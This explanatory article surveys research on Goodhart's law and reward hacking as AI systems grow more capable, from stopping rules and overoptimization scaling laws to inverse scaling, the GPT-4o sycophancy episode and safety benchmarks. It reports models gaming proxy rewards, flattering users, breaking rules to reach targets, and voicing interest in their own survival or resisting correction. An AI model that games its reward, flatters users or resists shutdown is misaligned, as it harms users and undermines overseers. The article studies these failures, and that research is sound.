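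Each possible schedule can be pictured as a point in a region with flat walls, and each reward as an arrow pointing in the direction that raises it fastest. Here, the arrows for the proxy and the true reward are about 37 degrees apart. Training follows the proxy's arrow until it hits a wall, then slides along the wall. Sliding may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the same picture applies to a wide class of decision problems. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a region with flat walls, and expected reward is linear over that region. As training continues, each unit of movement raises the proxy less, and moving along the next wall is more likely to reduce the true reward.

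"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests how often optimizing a proxy harder makes the true reward fall. It uses grids, trees and random worlds, each with a randomly chosen true reward, and blends that reward with a second random one to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. Real designers don't choose proxies at random, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

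Their geometry also leads to a rule for stopping in time. Suppose designers know that the proxy's arrow is at most an angle θ away from the true reward's arrow. They should stop training when

proxy gained per unit of movement < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow.

In the robot example, the proxy's arrow has a length of 2.24, so the limit is 2.24 × sin 37°, or about 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of movement while there is idle time, which is above the limit, but only 0.71 along the wall, which is below it. Training therefore stops when it reaches the wall, with five hours of each job, where the true reward is highest on this path.

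The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it can stop too early. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the robot's true reward had been 2x + y, stopping would have lost 5 points out of 20. In the experiments, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world.

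The rule also depends on a correct θ. Designers who wrongly believed the two arrows were at most 15 degrees apart would use a limit of 0.58, and the robot would go on to cook for all 10 hours. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expensive but accurate evaluations, such as expert judgments. The rule also requires knowing how often a policy takes each action in each situation, which is hard to calculate for a large system.

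### Two kinds of ignorance

Stopping optimization early helps if designers have a fairly good proxy. Marklund and colleagues' lower bound on the information in a safe objective, (1/p) × D, applies when nothing limits optimization. They base it on a comparison between two systems that know nothing about what people want.

A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network knows nothing about the world, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues call the best average result that such a system can achieve the "contemporary value."

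The other knows the world perfectly and maximizes an objective chosen without any information about people. A superintelligent robot might maximize a random function of its camera images, which could mean rearranging its surroundings into something unrecognizable. The primordial value is the best average result of maximizing such an objective. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be far lower than the contemporary value, because skill in pursuing an arbitrary goal is worse for people than no skill. They support this with examples and build it into their model, but don't derive it.

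They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between the two. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, so a "catastrophe" in their sense may be only slightly worse than having no AI.

The term D in the bound is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the threshold, and the second's is a baseline term, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the underlying results. If the baseline term is close to zero, a safe result would rarely happen by chance, and D is large.

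To see where 1/p comes from, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a capable system can bring about a given outcome. Imagine all outcomes sorted at random into a million boxes. After the designers have written the objective, one box is opened, and the system takes the highest-scoring outcome inside. For that choice to be safe, the objective has to convey about D bits of information on the box's contents. Since the designers don't know which box will be opened, the objective has to convey about D bits on each of the million boxes.

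### How large is the bound?

The table applies the formula to some made-up inputs, with a threshold of 0.5 in each row.

| Baseline term | p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes) |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) |

Designers could easily supply the 0.3 megabytes in the top row, and making the baseline term 10,000 times smaller only about quadruples that requirement. But the bound is only a minimum, so meeting it doesn't make an objective safe.

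The bound becomes prohibitive only with much more extreme inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches even one terabyte, the scale Marklund and colleagues have in mind, only if the baseline term is a decimal with almost 5 trillion zeros after the point. A tiny p is easier to defend, because if an outcome is a complete record of everything a system will ever observe, hardly any particular record is attainable.

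But most differences between such records don't matter to anyone. In the version of the theorem that groups equally good outcomes, p is the chance that a system can reach the most attainable group.

How much grouping helps depends on how the outcomes in a group are related. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If a group's outcomes are all attainable or all unattainable, p stays at one in a million and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound drops to 3.7 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue, plausibly, that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, but they don't show that this tendency is strong enough to keep the requirement large.

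The theorem also assumes that a system can't learn anything about what people want from the outcomes it can reach. But people have arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a system could learn a good deal about their wishes by studying hospitals and fire exits, including wishes that nobody had written into its objective. Marklund and colleagues recommend letting a system keep learning people's preferences from its surroundings and from feedback. Their bound doesn't apply to an objective that changes in this way.

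### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues derive Goldilocks' Law, under which some optimization can be better than none. Their model uses a KL penalty much like the one in RLHF. The system starts from a range of harmless, uninformed policies. Raising λ, which sets the optimization pressure, makes policies with high proxy scores more likely.

Suppose a system can follow any of 1,000 policies and is at first equally likely to follow each one. Of these, 900 do little (proxy 0, true reward 0.5), 99 are useful (proxy 2, true reward 0.9), and one exploits a loophole (proxy 3, true reward 0).

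| Optimization pressure λ | Average proxy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.79 | **0.79** |
| 5 | 2.60 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Optimizing a proxy moderately favors useful policies, because they far outnumber loopholes, but optimizing it strongly favors policies that exploit a loophole. Goldilocks' Law describes this pattern.

The law guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and designers may not have that one. If the loophole scored 1,000 on the proxy instead of 3, any pressure would lower the average true reward. The guaranteed gain may also be very small.

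### The case for a limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from results like these that developers should limit how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. They begin with the assumption that training produces a system that fully satisfies its training objective, and give three reasons why this is false:

- The model may be too small to represent the best solution.
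- The training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet. For example, a vision model that has seen insects mostly on leaves may fail to recognize one on a plate.
- Training stops before it finds the best solution that the model could represent.

Even a system that satisfied its training objective would be pursuing a proxy, because nobody can write down everything people want. So there is always a gap between what developers intend and what the system does. Maier and colleagues point out that without a formula for the true goal, nobody can know how heavy the tail of that gap's distribution is. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting model size.

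Maier and colleagues recommend less optimization pressure, but they also list a system's failure to fully maximize its proxy as an error. Stopping early would reduce the pressure by deliberately increasing that error.

They also acknowledge that the results about tails have been proved only for particular families of distributions. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, although the models' errors may still depend on true value. So we don't yet know whether strong Goodhart is the normal case.

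A more basic objection is that a turning point may exist but be far away. In the hiring example, the best pool size is about 130 applicants if one score in 1,000 is faulty, and about 50,000 if one in a million is. A company that has never seen a faulty score can't tell which rate applies, so continuing to enlarge the pool is risky, but the company also can't say that stopping now is best.

Some caution can still be sensible. Suppose the company thinks the two fault rates are equally likely and must choose between a pool of 130 applicants and one of 50,000. With the smaller pool, the expected true value of the person it hires is 2.3 if faults are common and 2.6 if they are rare, an average of about 2.4. With the larger pool, it is 0 if faults are common and 4.0 if they are rare, an average of 2.0, so the smaller pool is better. But if the company thought there was only a one-in-four chance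 that faults were common, the larger pool would be better, at 3.0 against 2.5. Justifying a particular limit therefore requires estimating how likely an early turning point is.

The company could also increase its pool gradually, check how well each new employee does, and go back to a smaller pool if results got worse. Maier and colleagues doubt that this would work with advanced AI. They expect strong optimization to favor systems that resist correction, since being shut down or modified would usually lower their score, and they think a sufficiently capable system could make the loss of control permanent. If they are right, developers need to limit optimization before they see any decline. Developers can measure the results they care about and look for the point where more optimization starts to make them worse only if people can still reverse a mistake.

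## What have experiments found when systems are made more capable?

Researchers can look for a turning point safely in a simulation, because they choose both the proxy and the true reward. They train systems of different capability on the proxy, then score them all on the true reward. They have found many cases in which the more capable system did worse. They have also found that a better proxy delays the decline, and that some declines reverse when models grow further.

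### Nine flawed proxies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of how reward hacking changes with capability. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its four simulations covered highway traffic, social-distancing rules in an epidemic, insulin doses for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid.

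The researchers wrote nine proxies, each with a deliberate flaw. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced the real goal with something related, such as average speed instead of commute time. One measured traffic only near a merge. For each proxy, the researchers trained neural networks of many sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

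| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Counts acceleration too lightly | Held up |
| Traffic | Counts lane changes too lightly | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Counts health too lightly | Held up |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Fell abruptly |
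| Riverraid | Counts smooth movement too lightly | Held up |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Held up |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Fell without a sudden change |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Pan and colleagues built the flaws themselves, so we can't infer from this how often real proxies fail.

The abrupt falls in true reward are more worrying because a developer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have expected the larger ones to be fine. Neither the proxy nor the true reward showed a problem until the networks passed a certain size and switched to a different kind of behavior. Pan and colleagues tried to detect this change by comparing each network's actions with those of a smaller network that people had checked. Every detector they reported did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

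### The car that would not merge

The clearest of the abrupt falls happened in a simulation of a ramp joining a highway. The network sets the acceleration of a car on the ramp. Simulated human drivers control the other cars and slow down when someone pulls in ahead of them. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed.

As a made-up example, suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all eleven travel at 50 km/h. If it stops on the ramp instead, the other ten continue at 60 km/h and the average speed is 600/11, or about 54.5 km/h, so stopping scores higher on the proxy.

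Average commute time is lower when the ramp car merges. If it merges, everyone travels at 50 km/h and a 10-kilometer trip takes 12 minutes. If it waits for an hour, its trip takes 70 minutes and the ten other cars take 10 minutes each, so the average rises to 15.5 minutes.

Cars controlled by the smaller networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly. The larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the passengers stuck.

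The other failures are less clear-cut. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which many people would call a success. Its true reward fell because Pan and colleagues included a political penalty for imposing rules before the public could see a reason for them.

In the diabetes simulation, the larger network reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues used average prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. At those prices, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. A patient who can't afford the insulin is worse off with the larger network, but one with good insurance may prefer it.

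### Other ways to make an agent more capable

Network size is only one measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues varied three others, each in a single simulation:

- **Training time:** In Riverraid, they trained with a proxy that counted smooth movement too lightly. The true reward rose at first and then fell, although making the network larger had done no such harm.
- **Precision:** When a traffic network could set its acceleration more finely, its proxy score barely changed and its true reward fell.
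- **Observation:** When the epidemic network received more test results, its proxy score stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

A proxy that still works after one kind of increase in capability can therefore fail after another. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have revealed the danger, because in most cases the two had a strong positive correlation, even in networks that had learned to exploit the difference between them.

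Greater capability also helped in some cases. With the Riverraid proxy that penalized shooting, larger networks flew better and survived longer, which earned them more points in the real game. But a few found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

### A larger judge and a larger writer

Pan's networks learned everything from the proxy, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before developers optimize it. Its reward also comes from another model. We can therefore ask separately what happens when the model writing the answers becomes more capable, when the reward model scoring them does, and when developers optimize more strongly for high scores.

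In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured all three. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies to predict which of two answers the larger model would score higher.

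They optimized the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gain in true reward closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

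Here α reflects how much each step helps at first, and β reflects how quickly further steps become harmful. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β).

The table applies the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and two made-up values of β.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.20 |
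|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | **1.00** | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | **1.25** |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the true reward well. This is better evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the data.

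Larger reward models had a lower β, so developers could optimize against them harder before the true reward fell. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Making the writer larger had little effect on how much it exploited the proxy. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same.

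Gao's result limits how far we can generalize from Pan's. In Pan's simulations, a network's size affected which tricks it could find. In Gao's experiment, the larger language model started with more skill but was under no more optimization pressure. However, Gao tested only two sizes and could easily have missed a trend.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how much replacing the proxy during training would help. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula gives an extra gain of βd × log k. Going from one stage to three adds 1.10 × βd, while going from three to five adds only 0.51 × βd. This fits the later simulation of repeated RLHF, in which the gains began to level off after three rounds.

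*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. Smaller, less capable models relied more on superficial features such as an answer's length, but correcting for length did not stop the decline in answer quality.

### A lawyer who never answers

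With a worse proxy, even a little optimization can be harmful. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. During training, the proxy score rose steadily while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

The model had not necessarily become worse at law. It was told to put its answer on the last line, and every response was cut off at 256 tokens (pieces of words). Because the proxy rewarded even longer responses, the model usually reached the limit before giving its answer. It gave a properly formatted answer 90% of the time before training and 10.9% afterwards. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers.

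A higher token limit might have restored many of the missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model had learned to avoid giving a definite answer or had run out of tokens. In either case, a lawyer's client would have received a longer document with more citations but no advice.

### How much data supports how much search

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence that developers allow and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

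√(the smaller of K and log M).

They derive it from a simple model in which each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve. If a developer allows little divergence from the original model, the best answers can't be reached. Allowing more divergence makes them reachable, but the developer still needs enough data to recognize them. The tighter of these two limits determines the gain.

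To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model judge pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its judgments. For 128 new prompts, each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers, and the researchers recorded the highest true reward it reached at any level of search.

With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. Log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to separate the two, and the square root of M explained only 80.3%. For the two larger proxies, the proposed formula fitted significantly better than all the alternatives when the judgments were noise-free. It also fitted well when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the judgments, though not clearly better than log M.

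Because of the logarithm, adding data improves safety slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues advise developers to increase the divergence budget, K, in line with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 800,000 answers. But the gain their proof guarantees stops growing at about half that divergence, equivalent to choosing among only about 1,500. Both figures assume that every comparison is relevant to the prompt, and they shrink if few are. The advice therefore shows how the budget should change with the amount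 of data, but it doesn't give a safe value for a particular model.

In their mathematical model, optimizing an ideal proxy never lowers the true reward, which levels off with further search once the data run out. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from proxies that generalize wrongly from their data, for example by always scoring longer answers higher.

Neither experiment involved human judges. If people choose answers that merely look good, a proxy can match their choices perfectly and still fail them. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers, and did not train a language model on the proxy.

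### When larger language models did worse

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written. Predicting text is also a proxy goal, because users usually want a correct answer rather than the most likely continuation.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. People gave truthful answers 94% of the time, and the best model did so 58% of the time. The largest models were generally the least truthful. If many web pages repeat a myth, a model that predicts web pages better will repeat it more reliably. Lin and colleagues concluded that training on a different objective was more promising than making models larger.

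*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest that offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 entries, eleven won the smallest prize, $5,000, and none qualified for a larger one. People found the winning tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

- **Memory overrides instructions.** Asked to repeat a sentence exactly, typo included, a larger model was more likely to correct the typo.
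- **The model copies human mistakes.** Larger models did worse at concluding that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false", perhaps because people often get this wrong in writing.
- **An easier task gets in the way.** When the contestants added "not" to ordinary quiz questions, larger models tended to answer the original question.
- **The examples mislead.** In one task, the model had to judge whether a bet was worth taking. In all the examples, good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model could learn to judge by the result alone.

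The contest models were trained with between about 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google gave the same eleven tasks to PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computing power as the largest in the contest. As model size increased, performance still declined steadily on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

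Wei and colleagues think small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models score worse than chance because they do the easier task, and large models can tell the two apart. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but adding one worked example to the prompt changed all four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped trends. They also cite results that show a U-shaped trend on TruthfulQA.

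Despite the recovery, the largest model did no better than the smallest on several tasks. McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite trend. On a task in which models had to ignore instructions hidden in their input, performance first improved with size and then got worse.

Given these results, a developer can't assume that a larger model will fix a failure, or that one that has grown with model size so far will keep growing. Larger models do better on most tasks, but the contest rewarded people for finding failures, so its eleven winning tasks aren't representative.

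### Thinking for longer

Developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more time to reason. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps usually improve the results. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more steps don't improve the results.

In one task, the model must count its fruits after reading that it has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability. The answer is always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy dropped to 85–90%, or to about 80% when the prompt contained irrelevant computer code instead of the probabilities. The model often reached the simple answer in its reasoning and then returned to the distraction.

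OpenAI's o3 behaved differently. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, it stayed fairly stable on the probability version and improved with longer reasoning on the code version. Under the same condition, DeepSeek R1 also stayed stable on the probability version. But when R1 chose how long to reason and the prompt contained five distractions, its accuracy was about 70% in its shortest attempts and 30% in its longest.

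Researchers can see what extra reasoning does by telling a model to reason for longer. When the model chooses the length itself, a long attempt may be a sign that it was already confused. On logic puzzles, for example, Claude Opus 4 and some other models improved when researchers asked for more reasoning, but their longer attempts tended to be worse when they chose the length themselves.

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic tests, they found that longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy. It also caused little decline on the contest tasks where larger models had done worse, so increasing a model's size and letting it reason for longer seem to cause different failures. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer, but this was in answers to survey-style questions and may not predict what the model would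 do.

### Wrong goals or a hot mess?

A system can fail because it pursues the wrong goal or because it pursues no goal consistently. The paperclip maker is the standard example of the first kind of failure. In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent systems tend to pursue goals less consistently, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. If he is right, an advanced AI's failures would look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

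The early evidence came from a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, famous humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by how consistently they pursue their goals. Those ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on consistency. But people may find it harder to recognize the goals of a more intelligent entity, and its behavior would then look inconsistent to them even when it wasn't.

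Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on models. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If the correct answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 has a mean squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

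Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. This held even among attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced that share in most of them, so length alone may not be the cause.

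The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

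A model can become "less coherent" in this technical sense while its answers become more consistent, because incoherence here is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a new one has 1 for each. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, yet the new model's answers vary far less and its total error is a tenth of the old one's. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, objects that the paper moves between this technical meaning and the ordinary one. A commenter on the post points out that AI companies compete to build models that stay coherent over longer tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models are becoming incoherent in the ordinary sense. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that something unrelated to the models themselves could explain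 the results.

If variance is the problem, developers can partly remedy it by averaging several attempts at each question. Variance then falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, which Hägele and colleagues confirmed for up to 32 attempts. Averaging doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

Averaging does not reduce bias, and a flawed proxy produces bias. Suppose designers want the answer 0 but their training rewards 3. A weak model might give answers scattered widely around 3, while a model that optimized the training objective perfectly would answer 3 every time, with no variance but a squared error of 9. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they believed the training objective was about right, so their results don't cover this case. They worry that where the objective is wrong, this bias would come to make up most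 of the error as models become more capable and their other errors disappear.

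## Do deployed AI systems do more of what their developers want as they become more capable?

Researchers can score a model on the true reward in controlled tests, but developers can't do this for a product they release. They judge a new model by users' reactions, tests of its behavior and the incidents they learn of. Newer models often do better by these measures, but much of the improvement comes from changes in what developers train them to do, and some of the more capable models have behaved worse.

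### A small model that people preferred to a large one

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, but it had learned only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) changed GPT-3's training objective. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. The rankings supplied the proxy objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The resulting models are called InstructGPT.

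The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was about 135 times as large. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. In tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

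Any training on instructions might have helped, so Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Compared with a GPT-3 that had learned only from the contractors' examples, InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. The public collections did not closely match what OpenAI's customers wanted. Almost half of the customers' requests were for new text, such as a story, and only 3.5% were for classification.

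The new training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of the original text prediction into the reinforcement learning reversed much of this decline.

OpenAI ran the whole study, and the contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data. A separate group of contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than its trainers' preferences. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than human values in general.

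### An update that users liked

A reward based on people's approval can favor answers that please them over answers that help them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version showed what researchers call sycophancy: it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

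OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

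The table uses made-up scores to show how a useful signal can do this when it gets too much weight.

| | Main reward | User approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 8 | 5 | **7.4** | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | **7.2** |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than a third of the weight. Below that, the approval signal could improve other answers without making the model sycophantic, so a developer who tested it at a low weight would have seen only benefits.

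OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. The company tried the update on a small number of users, and measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

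According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the GPT‑4o update had led one in 100,000 of them to make a harmful decision, that would have been 5,000 people. OpenAI does not say how many people the update harmed.

The update was mostly meant to improve the model's personality and helpfulness, so the episode is evidence more about the choice of reward than about capability. Greater capability may still make sycophancy worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of twelve leading models in which larger models were more sycophantic. The suggested reason is that the larger models were better at working out what the user already believed.

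### Do safety scores rise with capability?

Developers use benchmarks to test for many kinds of bad behavior besides sycophancy. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether more capable models do better on these tests. They first combined results from 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results on those 12 benchmarks.

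They then compared the models' order by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using a rank correlation, which is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping the middle two in one order gives 80%. The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher is safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
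|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
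| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with general capability about as strongly as math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate with each other (81.5%). Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure capability.

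On some of these tests, more capable models give people more of what they want. A user who gets a true answer benefits whether it came from better values or better knowledge. The TruthfulQA result, like some later tests of larger models, also reverses the early finding that the largest models were the least truthful.

Ren and colleagues warn against counting such gains as progress in safety research, a practice they call safetywashing. For example, a company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce that it had made AI safer, even though the same model would probably also know more about weapons. They advise developers to claim a safety improvement only if it goes beyond what greater capability would have brought, and suggest that researchers concentrate on problems that larger models won't fix.

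The benchmarks at the top of the table mostly test knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction only tentatively and say that researchers should measure each benchmark's correlation instead of guessing it. They also found a correlation of −65.6% for sycophancy among models without chat training, so training on users' approval can't be its only cause.

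### Models of similar capability that behave differently

A correlation across models doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because developers who build more capable models often change the safety training too. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate a model's size from its age. It gives models a task in which they appear to have already started misbehaving, and measures how often they stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stopped about 94% of the time, while the older Claude 3 Haiku stopped about 58% of the time.

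Release date predicted the results better than size did. Claude 4.5 Haiku stopped about 91% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a larger but slightly older model from the same company, about 76%. Haiku probably did better because its safety training was more recent. Models pointed out the earlier misbehavior less often than they stopped. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, about 48%, and most models were below 10%.

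The effect of size can also differ between developers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents a performance target they can reach more easily by breaking a rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss model with 120 billion parameters was unsafe in 12.5% of the cases where the 20-billion-parameter version had been safe. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one had failed, and worse in only 1.2%.

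The benchmark's explanation is that a more capable model is better both at finding ways to reach the target and at foreseeing the harm from a shortcut. The model's training determines which of these abilities influences its plan more. This explanation fits the results, but two model families are too few to test it.

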